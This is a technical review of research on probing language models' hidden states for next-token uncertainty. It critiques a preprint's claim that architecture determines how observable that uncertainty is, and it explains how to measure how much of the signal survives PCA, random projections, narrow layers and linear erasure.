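Among models of equal size, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B differ most, with scores of 0.263 and 0.091. The Qwen probe scored at least 0.225 in every fit, while the Llama probe never scored above 0.102. Even the small score that remains for Llama after the controls may come from imperfect controls. When Carmichael replaced the linear control for confidence and norm with a nonlinear one, Llama's score fell to −0.005, whereas GPT-2 small's rose slightly.

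Models with the same number of layers, number of attention heads and hidden size can score very differently. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, 32 heads and a hidden size of 4,096, but they score 0.313 and 0.093. Similarly, GPT-2 Medium scores 0.290 despite having the same 24 layers, 16 heads and hidden size of 1,024 as Pythia 410M. These two designs differ in other ways, such as that Pythia runs the attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel, while GPT-2 runs them one after the other.

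Carmichael acknowledges that no tested shape scores low under every training recipe, and limits the causal claim to models trained with the same recipe. That claim is narrower than the preprint's title, *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*.

The drop within the Llama family, from 0.286 at 1B to 0.091 at 3B, resembles the one in Pythia but may have a different cause. Controlling for confidence and norm removes 64% of the raw correlation in Llama 3.2 3B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 39% in Pythia 410M. The Llama comparison is also less controlled because, as Carmichael notes, Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning larger ones and training the pruned models to imitate larger models' outputs, and the 8B model belongs to an earlier release.

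The Gemma results don't fit neatly into high and low groups either. The 4B model scored 0.191, between Carmichael's two thresholds. The 1B model scored highest, at 0.388, but a probe with random weights scored 0.213 on the same model, so much of the 0.388 probably comes from the geometry of the model's hidden states.

Instruction tuning usually changes the score little. Across five Qwen 2.5 sizes and Mistral 7B, all but one of the instruction-tuned models scored between 0.009 lower and 0.035 higher than their base models. The exception was Qwen 2.5 0.5B, whose score rose from 0.215 to 0.312. Its architecture did not change, so training alone caused this increase, which is almost as large as the gap between Pythia 1.4B and Pythia 2.8B.

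### Is the architecture the cause?

In the Pythia suite, every model with 24 layers has 16 heads, and no other model does, so the results can't separate the effect of depth from that of head count. More depth is not harmful in itself, since the models with 32 and 36 layers score above 0.2. More heads are not harmful in themselves either. The hypothesis must therefore be that the combination is harmful under Pythia's training recipe, but Carmichael offers no mechanism.

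Alternatively, something may go wrong in models with roughly 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Carmichael rejects this because Pythia 1B is in the middle of that range and scores 0.246. However, Pythia 1B is unusual in the number format used to train it. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, trained it in bf16 after loss spikes late in training corrupted an fp16 version. A copy of the suite's documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists fp16 for all the other models. Both formats use 16 bits per number, but bf16 covers a wider range of values with less precision.

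The 1B and 1.4B models differ in number format and learning rate as well as shape, although Carmichael describes shape as the only difference. Neither number format nor learning rate is likely to explain the whole pattern, because five models trained in fp16 score above 0.2, and the 410M and 1B models have the same peak learning rate but very different scores. Still, the argument against a size effect depends entirely on one model, which was trained in a different format from all the others.

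Carmichael supports the grouping with an exact permutation test. Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight sizes, the pair with 24 layers and 16 heads differs most from the other six in average score, which gives a p-value of 1/28, or 0.036. But the pair with the two lowest scores always differs most, whichever models it contains, and Carmichael appears to have chosen the grouping after seeing the scores.

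A more informative measure is how often, by chance, the two lowest-scoring models would share a feature that could explain their scores. In six of the 28 pairs, the two models share a depth, head count, width or learning rate that no other size has, so the two lowest would form such a pair about 21% of the time even if the scores had nothing to do with these features. Adding the deduplicated 1.4B run lowers Carmichael's p-value to 0.012, but only by counting one design twice.

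The deduplicated run is stronger evidence on its own. It is a full training run on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents, and it reproduced the low score almost exactly, so the score is probably not a fluke of the original 1.4B run. Biderman and colleagues released deduplicated versions of all eight sizes, so the other seven can be checked the same way.

There is less evidence that the 410M result is stable. Carmichael's seven fits used different starting weights for the probe but the same trained model, so their spread of 0.001 doesn't show how much the score would vary between training runs. Van der Wal and colleagues have released nine more 410M runs with different starting weights and data order. Two of their 410M runs had loss spikes and unusual accuracy, but results from the linguistic probes were generally similar across runs. If the low score is due to the architecture,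 most of the nine new models should also score about 0.10.

Carmichael also considers whether the probes are too weak. A nonlinear probe, tuned over 12 combinations of settings, raised the score on held-out text from 0.126 to 0.139 for Pythia 410M and from 0.129 to 0.172 for Pythia 1.4B. Both scores stayed below the healthy range. Models in that range gained between 0.002 and 0.067 with the nonlinear probe, so the low-scoring models don't seem to have an unusually large nonlinear signal, at least not one detectable by a small network.

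On the amount of data, Carmichael replies that the low-scoring models remain low with far more tokens than a probe needs. This is less convincing for Pythia 410M, whose probe would have about 358,000 training tokens at the standard 350 per dimension. The slightly narrower Qwen 2.5 0.5B needed about 540,000, while GPT-2 small needed 270,000, so the requirement varies between models. The reply is more convincing for the 1.4B model, with 717,000 tokens, and Llama 3.2 3B, with a million or more.

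The output-controlled scores are also lowest in the three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads. Carmichael takes this as further support, but it isn't independent, because both scores come from the same probe. The output-controlled score can also change a lot between analyses. GPT-2 XL scores 0.174 in one of the preprint's analyses and 0.084 in another, a difference about twice as large as the gap between Pythia 410M and Pythia 2.8B. In the first analysis, the score rose steadily with size in the GPT-2 family, while the second, which used matched token budgets, showed no trend.

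The causal claim rests on a single-author preprint, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. Carmichael has published the code and result files, and estimates that regenerating the results takes hours to days on one data-centre GPU. Separating the effects of depth and head count would take more compute because it requires training new models, such as one with 24 layers and 8 heads on the same data as Pythia 410M.

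## How to measure retention and loss through a narrow layer

Hidden size did not explain the differences between the Pythia models, but those models also differ in depth, head count and learning rate. Compressing the hidden states of a single trained model shows more directly how many dimensions a readout of uncertainty needs, because the model, text and target stay the same and only the number of dimensions available to the probe changes.

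### Three things called narrow

A narrow layer, in the literal sense, outputs fewer numbers than it receives. Every attention head in GPT-2 small is an example, since it maps 768-dimensional states to 64-dimensional vectors. A researcher can also insert a narrow layer, such as one matrix that maps 768 coordinates to 64 and another that maps them back. An attention head only adds to the residual stream, so whatever it drops can still reach later layers through the stream. An inserted layer limits what later layers receive only if its output replaces the state in the stream. Even then, attention can bring in information from other positions unless the researcher compresses those too.

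"Narrow" can also describe a readout that uses only a few directions of a full-width state, which restricts the probe without changing the network. A linear probe is the extreme case because its output is a single number, w·h. Compressing every state to that number would not change the probe's score. High retention therefore means little if the researcher used the target to choose the compression.

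Full-width states can also vary mostly along a few directions. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measures this in image classifiers by counting the principal components that make up 98% of the variance in a layer's input. Four layers of ResNet50 each turn 1,152 input values into 128 output values, a ratio of 9. Dividing the 98% count by the 128 outputs instead gives a ratio of 3.5 in one layer and 6.8 to 7.6 in the other three. A linear decoder recovered 85% of the input's variance in the layer with the 3.5 ratio and 38% to 52% in the others. The number of units alone is a poor guide to how much a layer compresses. But a low effective dimension doesn't show which directions encode a particular target, and entropy could depend entirely on the remaining 2% of the variance.

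### Scoring a probe before and after compression

The basic procedure has five steps.

1. Fit a probe on the full d-dimensional states and record its score, S(d), on held-out documents.
2. Choose k directions using only the training states, and replace each state with its k coordinates along them.
3. Fit a new probe on the compressed states, select the ridge penalty again, and record the score, S(k), on the same held-out documents.
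4. Repeat for a range of k, such as 1, 2, 4 and so on up to d.
5. Repeat with random directions, using several draws for each k.

The usual choice in step 2 is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. Slawski (2017), in *On Principal Components Regression, Random Projections, and Column Subsampling*, derives the expected error of a least-squares fit after PCA. In the notation used here, the error beyond that of the best linear predictor is

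Σ s(j)² a(j)² + σ² k/n,

where the sum runs over the dropped directions, s(j)² is the variance along direction j, a(j) is the best predictor's weight on it, σ² is the variance of the noise in the target, and n is the number of samples. The sum is the signal that PCA discards. The other term is the cost of estimating k weights from limited data.

Compression reduces the R² lost to estimation error, so a compressed probe can score higher than the original. With GPT-2 small, 10,000 tokens and noise that makes up 60% of the target's variance, estimation error lowers R² by about 0.046 for the full-width probe and about 0.004 for a 64-dimensional probe. Retention could then exceed 100% just because the original probe had too little data. At Carmichael's standard of 350 tokens per dimension, the full-width probe loses less than 0.002.

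Projecting onto random directions gives a baseline for how much of the score would remain if the compression treated all directions equally. *Random Projections For Large-Scale Regression* (Thanei, Heinze and Meinshausen, 2017) shows that when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a random projection from d dimensions to k keeps k/d of the explained variance on average. This is because the probe's weights form a single vector, and a random k-dimensional subspace captures on average k/d of its squared length. Going from 768 dimensions to 64 therefore keeps an average of 1/12, or about 8%, so an R² of 0.6 would fall to 0.05. Correlations, including the rank correlations in Carmichael's study, would need a higher baseline of roughly the square root of this fraction, or 29%.

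For real hidden states, k/d is only a rough guide because variance differs across directions. According to Thanei and colleagues, the shares of signal kept along the principal directions still add up to k, but directions with more variance keep larger shares. By their bound, a random projection to 64 dimensions keeps on average at least 85% of the signal in a direction with 10% of the total variance, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 6% for a direction with 0.1%. Projecting the actual states is safer than assuming k/d.

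If PCA retains more than random projections of the same size, the target's signal lies mainly in high-variance directions, and if it retains less, the signal lies mainly in directions that PCA drops. Slawski proves that random projections can roughly match the prediction error of PCA when they have somewhat more dimensions, so comparing whole curves of score against k is more useful than comparing scores at a single k.

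### Retention and loss depend on the scale

Retention is the ratio S(k)/S(d), and loss is the difference S(d) − S(k). The two measures can rank the same results differently. A fall in R² from 0.60 to 0.40 and a fall from 0.25 to 0.05 are both losses of 0.20, but retention is 67% in the first case and 20% in the second.

Ratios become useless when the original score is near zero. Pythia 1.4B has an output-controlled score of 0.003, so ordinary variation between fits could produce almost any retention value, including a negative one. Reporting both original scores with the ratio avoids this problem.

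Retention also changes with the scale of the score, even when the predictions are identical. The table shows the same fall in R² on three scales.

| Scale | Before | After | Retention | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, √R² | 0.77 | 0.63 | 82% | 0.14 |
| Explained variance, R² | 0.60 | 0.40 | 67% | 0.20 |
| Information in nats, −½ ln(1 − R²) | 0.46 | 0.26 | 56% | 0.20 |

The last row assumes that the target and the probe's prediction have a joint Gaussian distribution. This scale gives more weight to changes near a perfect score. A fall in R² from 0.9 to 0.8 is a loss of 0.35 nats, while a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 is a loss of 0.06 nats.

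Both R² and the nat scale can be derived from usable information, which is the reduction in prediction loss that a state makes possible for a given family of predictors. With the fixed-variance Gaussian predictors of Xu and colleagues, usable information is proportional to R², and retention is 67%. If the predictors can also fit the error variance, usable information is −½ ln(1 − R²), and retention is 56%. Neither figure is more correct, so a claim such as "two thirds of the uncertainty signal survives" is ambiguous without a scale. Predictive entropy is never negative and tends to be skewed, so −½ ln(1 − R²) only approximates its mutual information with the probe's output.

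Usable information also helps explain when a loss can be negative. After a linear compression, any linear probe on the k coordinates is equivalent to a linear probe on the full state. The best possible linear score therefore can't rise, and any apparent gain must come from limited data or the ridge penalty. A nonlinear narrow layer can produce a real gain by computing a quantity that a linear probe can't, such as the size of a logit difference.

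### Retention beyond a baseline

A compressed state can keep most of a probe's raw score yet lose nearly everything that output confidence doesn't already show. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, offer a way to measure this. They fit one probe on a baseline B alone and another on B together with the hidden state h. The difference in performance estimates the conditional usable information,

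I(h → y | B) = H(y | B) − H(y | B, h),

where each H is the lowest expected prediction loss that the probe family can achieve from those inputs.

Fitting separate probes on h and B and subtracting their scores can miss information that h adds to B. Suppose a state encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it ambiguous. A probe on that state would score worse than a baseline probe on word identity, so subtraction would give a negative result even though the state adds information. A probe that receives both inputs can combine them, so its score can reflect what the state adds.

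Conditional probing partly resolved the earlier puzzle about word identity in ELMo. With separate probes, the first layer predicted part of speech better than the input embeddings by 0.20 bits, and the second layer by 0.16 bits. With conditional probing, the advantages were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. About half of the apparent decline between layers therefore came from losing information that was already in the embeddings.

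For a narrow layer, the target could be token loss, and the baseline could be output confidence, either alone or with predictive entropy. The invented R² scores below show how much the choice of baseline can matter.

| Inputs to the probe | R² for token loss |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.30 |
| Full state | 0.34 |
| Compressed state | 0.31 |
| Confidence and full state | 0.36 |
| Confidence and compressed state | 0.32 |

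The compressed state scores 0.31 and the full state scores 0.34, so raw retention is 91%. The full state adds 0.06 beyond what output confidence provides, while the compressed state adds only 0.02, so retention of that gain is 33%. High raw retention could therefore mean only that output confidence is easy to compress.

Another option is to use the compressed state as the baseline and measure what the full state adds. For linear probes and a linear compression, this equals the ordinary loss, because a linear probe can already compute the compressed coordinates from the full state. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What to Preserve in Recursive Computation*, start from the Shannon version of this quantity, I(Y; U | Z, C), where Y is the target, U the state before compression, Z the state after it and C any context that bypasses the compression. Since they can't estimate it directly, they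 compare ridge-regression scores before and after compression. The context term is relevant to transformers because, if a researcher compresses the state at only one position, later attention blocks can still use the uncompressed states at the others, and information available there is not lost to the model.

### When the information survives but the linear readout fails

The two-token example shows why a linear probe's score can fall even when no information is lost. In that example, z was the logit of token A minus the logit of token B, and it took the values −4, 0 and 4 equally often.

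Suppose a layer stores z and its size as two coordinates and a researcher uses PCA to compress them to one dimension. The coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 10.7 for z and 3.6 for its size, so PCA keeps z.

| What passes through | Linear R² for entropy | Best nonlinear R² for entropy | Which token is favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| z and its size | 1 | 1 | Recoverable |
| z only | 0 | 1 | Recoverable |
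| Size of z only | 1 | 1 | Lost |

With z alone, linear retention is zero, but a nonlinear decoder can still compute the entropy exactly. This is accessibility loss.

If the layer keeps the size instead, entropy remains perfectly decodable, but a decoder can't tell whether A or B is the likely token when the size is 4. The best next-token prediction is then 50/50 every time, which raises the expected token loss from 0.29 to 0.69 nats. A narrow layer can therefore retain all the information about the model's uncertainty while losing information the model needs for prediction.

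The result also depends on the scale of each coordinate. If the layer stored the size of z multiplied by two, that coordinate would have a variance of 14.2, and PCA would keep it instead of z. An unpenalised probe on the full state would score 1 either way. Low retention under PCA may therefore mean only that the model stores the relevant signal at a small scale. Standardising each coordinate first removes these differences in scale, but it also changes which directions PCA selects, so it makes sense to report both versions.

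Random directions do better than PCA in this example. In the original units, a random one-dimensional projection keeps 37% of the explained variance in entropy on average, while PCA keeps none. After standardising, the average for a random projection rises to 50%, as the k/d rule predicts.

### Checking the decoder

A nonlinear decoder, usually a small neural network, can reveal accessibility loss. Like the linear probe, it should be fitted both before and after compression. Suppose compression reduces the linear R² from 0.60 to 0.40 but the nonlinear R² only from 0.75 to 0.70. Linear retention is 67% and nonlinear retention is 93%, so most of the linear loss is a loss of accessibility. Without the nonlinear score on the full state, compression could appear to have raised R² from 0.60 to 0.70.

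In exact arithmetic, a decoder of unlimited power could identify each prompt even after a random projection to a single number, so its results would not be informative. The information a nonlinear decoder recovers therefore always depends on the decoder's size and training data.

Spiridonov and colleagues give a useful example of how to check this, although they study vision networks and try to recover a layer's own input, not the network's uncertainty. They start with a linear decoder that has an exact solution, then add a small nonlinear network whose hidden layer is 1, 4 or 16 times as wide as the layer's output. The added network initially contributes nothing, so training starts from the linear solution. If R² still changes between the two widest decoders, neither result establishes the limit of what a decoder could recover. As a separate control, they fit the same decoders to shuffled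 targets.

Before running the study, Spiridonov and colleagues required that R² change by less than 0.01 between the two widest decoders in at least 80% of cases, and that the shuffled-target score stay below 0.1 in at least 90%. These conditions held in only 63% and 58% of the 60 cases, respectively. The first condition held in all 21 cases where the output was wide enough for the input's effective dimension, but in only 44% of the other 39, where the layer really was narrow. They therefore treat their scores as lower bounds.

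With shuffled targets, the decoder's average R² on held-out data was 0.107 with a multiplier of 4 and 0.124 with a multiplier of 16. These positive scores are puzzling because memorising random pairings should not help on new data, which suggests that something other than memorisation contributed. For a single target such as entropy, the shuffled score should be at or slightly below zero. A clearly positive score would be a reason to check for leakage between the training and held-out text.

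Comparisons were more stable than absolute scores. When trained layers were compared with randomly initialised ones, the sign of the difference was the same for the linear and widest decoders in 18 of 20 cases. This may not hold for entropy, but the result suggests that a study could rank two compression methods even if it can't establish how much information either removes. If a nonlinear decoder outperforms the linear probe after compression, the probe missed information, but a failure to outperform it doesn't rule out information that a larger decoder might recover.

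### Reconstructed states

Many compression methods can also map the k numbers back to a full-width state, but the error of that reconstruction is a poor substitute for scoring the target. In a Gaussian model of layers from ResNet18, Spiridonov and colleagues found that trained filters sometimes preserved less information than random ones but allowed more accurate reconstruction. Reconstruction R² gives most weight to high-variance directions, while mutual information also counts low-variance ones. A reconstruction could therefore match 98% of the variance and still lose the entropy signal.

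Applying the original probe to reconstructed states, without refitting it, tests whether the signal is still in the same direction and on the same scale. Suppose the probe originally predicted entropy perfectly, and reconstruction moves every state halfway towards the mean state. The probe's R² drops to 0.75, but its rank correlation stays at 1, and refitting brings R² back to 1. A gap between the original and refitted probes therefore shows that the encoding has changed, but not necessarily that information has been lost.

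With PCA, this test adds almost no information. The principal components are uncorrelated in the training data, so dropping some of them doesn't change the least-squares weights on the rest. The original probe on reconstructed states therefore makes the same predictions as the refitted probe on compressed states, unless their ridge penalties differ. The test is more useful for trained or nonlinear compression, where reconstruction can mix and rescale the original directions.

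### Erasing the linear signal

Compression to 64 dimensions removes 704 directions at once, most of which may have nothing to do with uncertainty. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a more selective edit that removes all linear information about a chosen target while changing the states as little as possible on average. For a single numerical target, its formula can be written as

r(h) = h − c (w·(h − μ)) / (w·c),

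where μ is the mean state, c is the vector of covariances between the coordinates and the target, and w is the vector of weights of the least-squares probe. The edit subtracts a multiple of c that depends on the probe's output. The covariance between the edited state and the target is then c − c(w·c)/(w·c), which is zero. No linear probe can do better than guessing the mean under squared error, at least on the data used to fit the edit.

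Applying a nonlinear decoder after this edit shows how much of the target can be recovered without any linear signal. In the two-token example, erasing entropy removes the linear signal for the size of z but leaves z itself, so the nonlinear decoder can still compute the size and scores 1. LEACE is a useful reference point for a narrow layer because it removes all linear signal for the target by removing only one direction.

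The guarantee does not extend to rank-based scores. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still separate two groups by AUROC when their average states are equal. Suppose a score is always 1 for uncertain tokens, while for certain tokens it is 0 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise. Both groups average 1, but the AUROC is 0.9. A positive rank correlation after LEACE therefore does not necessarily mean that erasure failed.

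The size of an edit can also change conclusions about where a signal matters. *LEACE* repeated an earlier experiment on part-of-speech information in BERT. The older erasure method removed 360 dimensions and had its greatest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and had its greatest effect at layer 11. The older method's result may largely reflect damage to other information, and compression to a few dimensions carries the same risk.

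### Running the rest of the model

To measure how compression changes the model's predictions, which a probe's score doesn't show, a researcher replaces the states at one layer with their reconstructions, runs the remaining layers, and compares the new next-token distribution q with the original p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q measures the overall change. The rise in average token loss measures how much worse the model predicts real text, and the correlation between the original and new entropies shows whether the model is still uncertain at the same positions.

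These measures can give the opposite result from the probe. In the two-token example, suppose the unembedding uses only the z coordinate, not the coordinate for its size, and reconstruction replaces the missing coordinate with its mean. If PCA keeps z, the output doesn't change, although linear retention for entropy is zero. If the compression keeps the size instead, retention is 100%, but the model gives both tokens a probability of 0.5 every time. The average divergence is then 0.40 nats, and the new entropy is 0.69 nats at every position, whether the original prediction was certain or uncertain.

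In a real model, almost any edit changes the output somewhat, and reconstructed states may be unlike any the later layers received in training. Comparing the edit with random edits of the same size helps separate the effect of losing specific information from general disruption. *LEACE* made this comparison for part of speech by erasing information at every layer of Pythia 1.4B. The model's loss rose from 0.70 bits per byte to 0.72 when the erased directions were random, and to 2.25 when they encoded part of speech. For a narrow layer, the equivalent control would be a random projection to the same k dimensions, reconstructed in the same way and applied at the same positions.

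## What narrow layers have been found to keep

No published study seems to have put a narrow layer into a language model and probed next-token entropy or token loss on both sides of it at several widths. The closest experiments train models with a narrow layer, but they measure how well the models predict text, not how well a probe can decode their uncertainty. Carmichael probes a suitable target and reports where the probe's direction lies, but not how the probe's score changes under compression. A few other studies compress hidden states before probing, but they probe for other targets, such as refusals or rhetorical questions.

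### A narrow layer before the output

A language model computes its logits from a much smaller hidden state, 768 numbers for 50,257 logits in GPT-2 small. If H is a matrix with one row for the last hidden state in each context, and U is the unembedding, the logits for all contexts form the matrix

L = H Uᵀ.

The logit matrix has rank at most 768, so every row is a weighted sum of the same 768 patterns over the vocabulary. Turning logits into log-probabilities subtracts one number from every entry in a row, which can raise the rank by at most one. If the true log-probabilities of text have a rank above 769, the model cannot match all of them exactly.

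In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) credit Yang and colleagues (2018) with describing this limit, called the softmax bottleneck. They also cite Godey and colleagues (2024) on small models whose performance levels off. Comparing small models with large ones can't isolate the bottleneck's effect, because a wider model also has larger attention and feed-forward blocks.

Godey and Artzi therefore varied only the output layer. Their models have six layers and a hidden size of 4,096. One matrix maps the last hidden state to D numbers, and a second turns these into 49,152 logits. They trained eight models, with D doubling from 32 to 4,096, on about 11 billion tokens of educational web text.

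Validation loss fell with every increase in D. The widest model reached the narrowest model's final loss after only 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the training. Even the last doubling, from 2,048 to 4,096, raised the average benchmark score by 0.55.

Godey and Artzi report no uncertainty probes. In their design, however, the model computes its whole output distribution from the D numbers, so they determine its predictive entropy exactly, even when D is 32. A linear probe might recover the entropy less well after the narrow layer than before it, but that would be accessibility loss. The layer can only lose information that doesn't affect the output, which could include signs of error that the output doesn't show. Retention could therefore be very different for predictive entropy and for the output-controlled score.

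The width of the narrow layer should also change the entropy. Entropy and average loss differ only in the mean logit they subtract, which is weighted by the model's own probabilities for entropy and taken over the tokens that actually occur for loss. In a fully trained model, multiplying all the logits by a common factor can't reduce the loss any further, which is true only if the two mean logits are equal on average. Average entropy then equals average training loss at any width, so a narrower model with a higher loss should also be more uncertain. Entropy probes on the eight models would therefore have somewhat different targets.

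### Why a rank limit need not remove entropy

Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability to any desired precision, however large the vocabulary. To see why this is plausible, suppose the tokens' unembedding vectors are evenly spaced around a circle. A state pointing towards one of them makes that token the most likely, and lengthening the state raises that token's probability from almost zero towards 1.

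Entropy moves in the opposite direction, from the log of the vocabulary size down to zero. Two dimensions can therefore combine any choice of top token with any entropy between those limits. (The final normalisation fixes the state's length, so a real model would need at least one more dimension to vary the part of it that affects the logits.)

On this circle, however, output confidence determines entropy. All states that give their top token a probability of 0.5 have the same entropy, so the model needs more dimensions to represent both of the distributions compared earlier, which had the same confidence but entropies of 0.69 and 2.65 nats. A severe rank limit may thus preserve confidence and a rough measure of entropy while losing detail about how the remaining probability is spread across other tokens. Some of Carmichael's signal comes from that detail, since controlling for entropy as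 well lowered the score on GPT-2 small.

Narrow layers probably do worst on contexts with many possible continuations. If only one token is plausible, the model mainly has to give it a high logit, but if fifty are equally plausible, it has to give all fifty nearly equal logits and keep the rest low. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) bases its analysis on this distinction, treating the output layer as a classifier on given hidden states and grouping contexts by how many tokens could follow.

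A narrow output layer can also interfere with how a model learns uncertainty, even when the layer could in principle express the correct value. The loss produces a correction for every logit, but these corrections must pass back through the output matrix to reach the rest of the network. In models from five families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3, Godey and Artzi found that the part of the correction that can't get through has 95% to 99% of the original's length. The part that does get through still has about 14% to 31% of the original length, because the two parts are at right angles and their squared lengths add.

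The effect appears in an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. After the first symbol, the correct entropy is zero, and two dimensions are enough to represent that. Models with a hidden size of 576, trained on vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 symbols, handled small vocabularies well at most learning rates. At the largest sizes, no learning rate tested led to proper convergence, and the models' samples often switched to the wrong symbol. A narrow layer can evidently leave a model uncertain even when the layer has enough dimensions to represent the correct prediction with certainty.

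### Narrow layers in the middle of the network

Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026), in *Variable-Width Transformers*, trained models whose middle layers are narrower than their first and last ones. The narrowest layer is three quarters of the way up and has 30% of the width of a standard model with the same number of parameters. In their 2-billion-parameter model, this layer has 480 coordinates instead of 1,600.

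The narrowed models predicted text slightly better. Loss fell from 3.452 to 3.430 at 200 million parameters and from 2.751 to 2.726 at 2 billion. Because the outer layers are wider in exchange, the result suggests that the middle layers need less capacity than the outer ones, not that removing capacity helps.

A narrow block reads and updates only some coordinates of the residual stream. The others bypass it unchanged, and later, wider layers can use them again, so not all the information has to pass through 480 numbers. An uncertainty signal stored in the bypassed coordinates would survive, although the narrow block couldn't read it.

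Wu and colleagues also tried a stricter version that gave the wider layers zeros in place of the missing coordinates. This performed worse, as did resizing the state with a trained projection. Perhaps the bypassed coordinates contain something that later layers use, though we can't tell from the difference in loss whether it relates to uncertainty.

### The direction of Carmichael's probe

The geometry appendix of Carmichael's preprint has the most relevant evidence on compressing an ordinary model. On GPT-2 small, the probe direction for residual loss is almost orthogonal to the first principal component of the hidden states (cosine 0.002). The first ten components together capture 3.7% of the probe direction, apparently measured by squared length. Carmichael concludes that the signal lies in a low-variance subspace and that standard dimensionality reduction would miss it.

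PCA can discard a signal of this kind because it ranks directions without using the target. It is harder to tell whether PCA discards Carmichael's signal, because the reported numbers describe the probe's weights and not its score after compression.

A random direction in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.036 with the first component, and the first ten components would capture 1.3% of it on average. The probe's direction is closer to perpendicular to the first component than most random directions are, but the first ten components capture nearly three times as much of it as they would of a random direction on average. Its overlap with the high-variance directions as a group therefore doesn't seem unusually low.

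Regression also gives small weights to high-variance directions even when they matter. A direction with 100 times the variance of another needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same influence on the probe's output. In a hypothetical spectrum, the first component holds 43% of the variance, the next nine hold 3% each, and the remaining 758 share the last 30% evenly. If the 3.7% is spread evenly over those nine, they supply about three quarters of the variance in the probe's output. Keeping ten components would then preserve most of the output despite their small share of the probe's weights.

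The result for the first component alone is more certain. With a cosine of 0.002 to the probe's direction, the first component would account for less than 3% of the variance in the probe's output even if it held 90% of the total variance and the other components shared the rest evenly. Compressing the states to that one component would therefore remove almost everything this probe uses.

Predictive entropy may behave differently. In the forum post on GPT-2 small discussed earlier, the first principal component had a correlation of about −0.55 with entropy from layer 6 to layer 9. The post is weak evidence, but it is compatible with Carmichael's result, because Carmichael's target excludes the part of the loss that output confidence predicts. The main uncertainty signal could lie along a high-variance direction, while the signal for the rest of the loss lies along other directions. PCA would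 then keep much of an entropy probe's score but little of the confidence-controlled score.

Carmichael also tested a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct each hidden state from a small selection of learned features. It had 24,576 features, 32 times the number of coordinates in a hidden state. A probe on the features scored 0.255, which is 89% of the 0.288 scored by a probe on the original states. The two probes' outputs had a rank correlation of 0.70, so they ranked many tokens differently.

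The preprint attributes the lower score to training the autoencoder for reconstruction, which favours high-variance directions. That is plausible, but a probe with 24,576 inputs also needs more data. GPT-2's standard budget of about 270,000 tokens would provide only 11 per feature, far below Carmichael's usual 350 per dimension. If the feature probe used that budget, estimation error could explain some or all of the drop. The autoencoder is also not a narrow layer, since it has more features than inputs, although it can still lose information by using only a few features at a time.

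### Widening the last-layer predictor

Another of Carmichael's tests varies the width of the predictor, not of the hidden states. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the last-layer network used for the output-controlled score normally compresses a state of 3,584 numbers to 64 hidden units before making its prediction. Widening it to as many as 512 units had little effect on the score, which is 0.137 at the standard width. Carmichael does not report separate scores for each width.

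The predictor learns its compression from the loss itself, so it only has to pass on one number, the prediction. Stability here therefore doesn't mean that the uncertainty signal fits into 64 dimensions of the state. An ordinary narrow layer might keep much less of the signal.

### Compression tests on other targets

Studies that apply PCA before probing other properties find very different effects. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) varied the number of components from 4 to 64. For each main target, accuracy at the best layer stayed within a 5-percentage-point range. Taking the best layer at each width can hide a larger drop at a particular layer. The sweep also stops at 64 components, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is retained relative to the full state.

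In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), keeping only the first 64 components changed a probe's AUROC by less than one percentage point across models and layers. The paper attributes this to the low variance of the remaining components, since the 64th holds well under 1% of the variance and later ones hold even less. But thousands of small components can together hold a large share of the variance, and even a small share can contain the signal.

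The choice of probe may matter more. This probe's direction is the difference between the average states of the two classes, with no adjustment for variance. For example, the class averages might differ by 5 along one direction, with a spread of 10 within each class. Along a second, uncorrelated direction, they might differ by only 0.4, but with a spread of 0.1, so the classes barely overlap.

| Probe | AUROC with both directions | AUROC with the first direction only |
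|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Best linear probe | 0.998 | 0.64 |

The difference-of-averages probe performs just as well after PCA removes the second direction, because noise from the first direction was already masking the second direction's signal. A small drop in this probe's performance therefore doesn't establish that the discarded components contained no signal.

The probes in *H-Probes* (2026) recover hierarchical structure while a model works through a traversal task. Their correlation with the target improved substantially as their width increased from 10 to 50 components. The paper still used 10 for its main experiments, because removing the larger subspaces had a less specific effect on the model's output.

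None of these targets is a close substitute for next-token uncertainty. Refusals and rhetorical questions concern whole prompts or sentences, while entropy can change sharply from one token to the next. Still, the contrast with hierarchy shows that no single number of components is safe for every target.

### The fall in effective dimension at mid-depth

Trained transformers also seem to compress their hidden states. *Layer by Layer* (Skean et al., 2025) found that matrix entropy drops in the middle layers of many models and later recovers. In this drop, sometimes called a compression valley, a few directions account for most of the variation among a text's hidden states. This might make uncertainty harder to decode there.

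*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces most of the drop to a single token, the first in the sequence. In the middle layers, the state at this position can become 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than usual. Many attention heads then direct most of their attention to it, making it what is called an attention sink. They retrieve almost no information from it, so attending to it works roughly like switching the head off.

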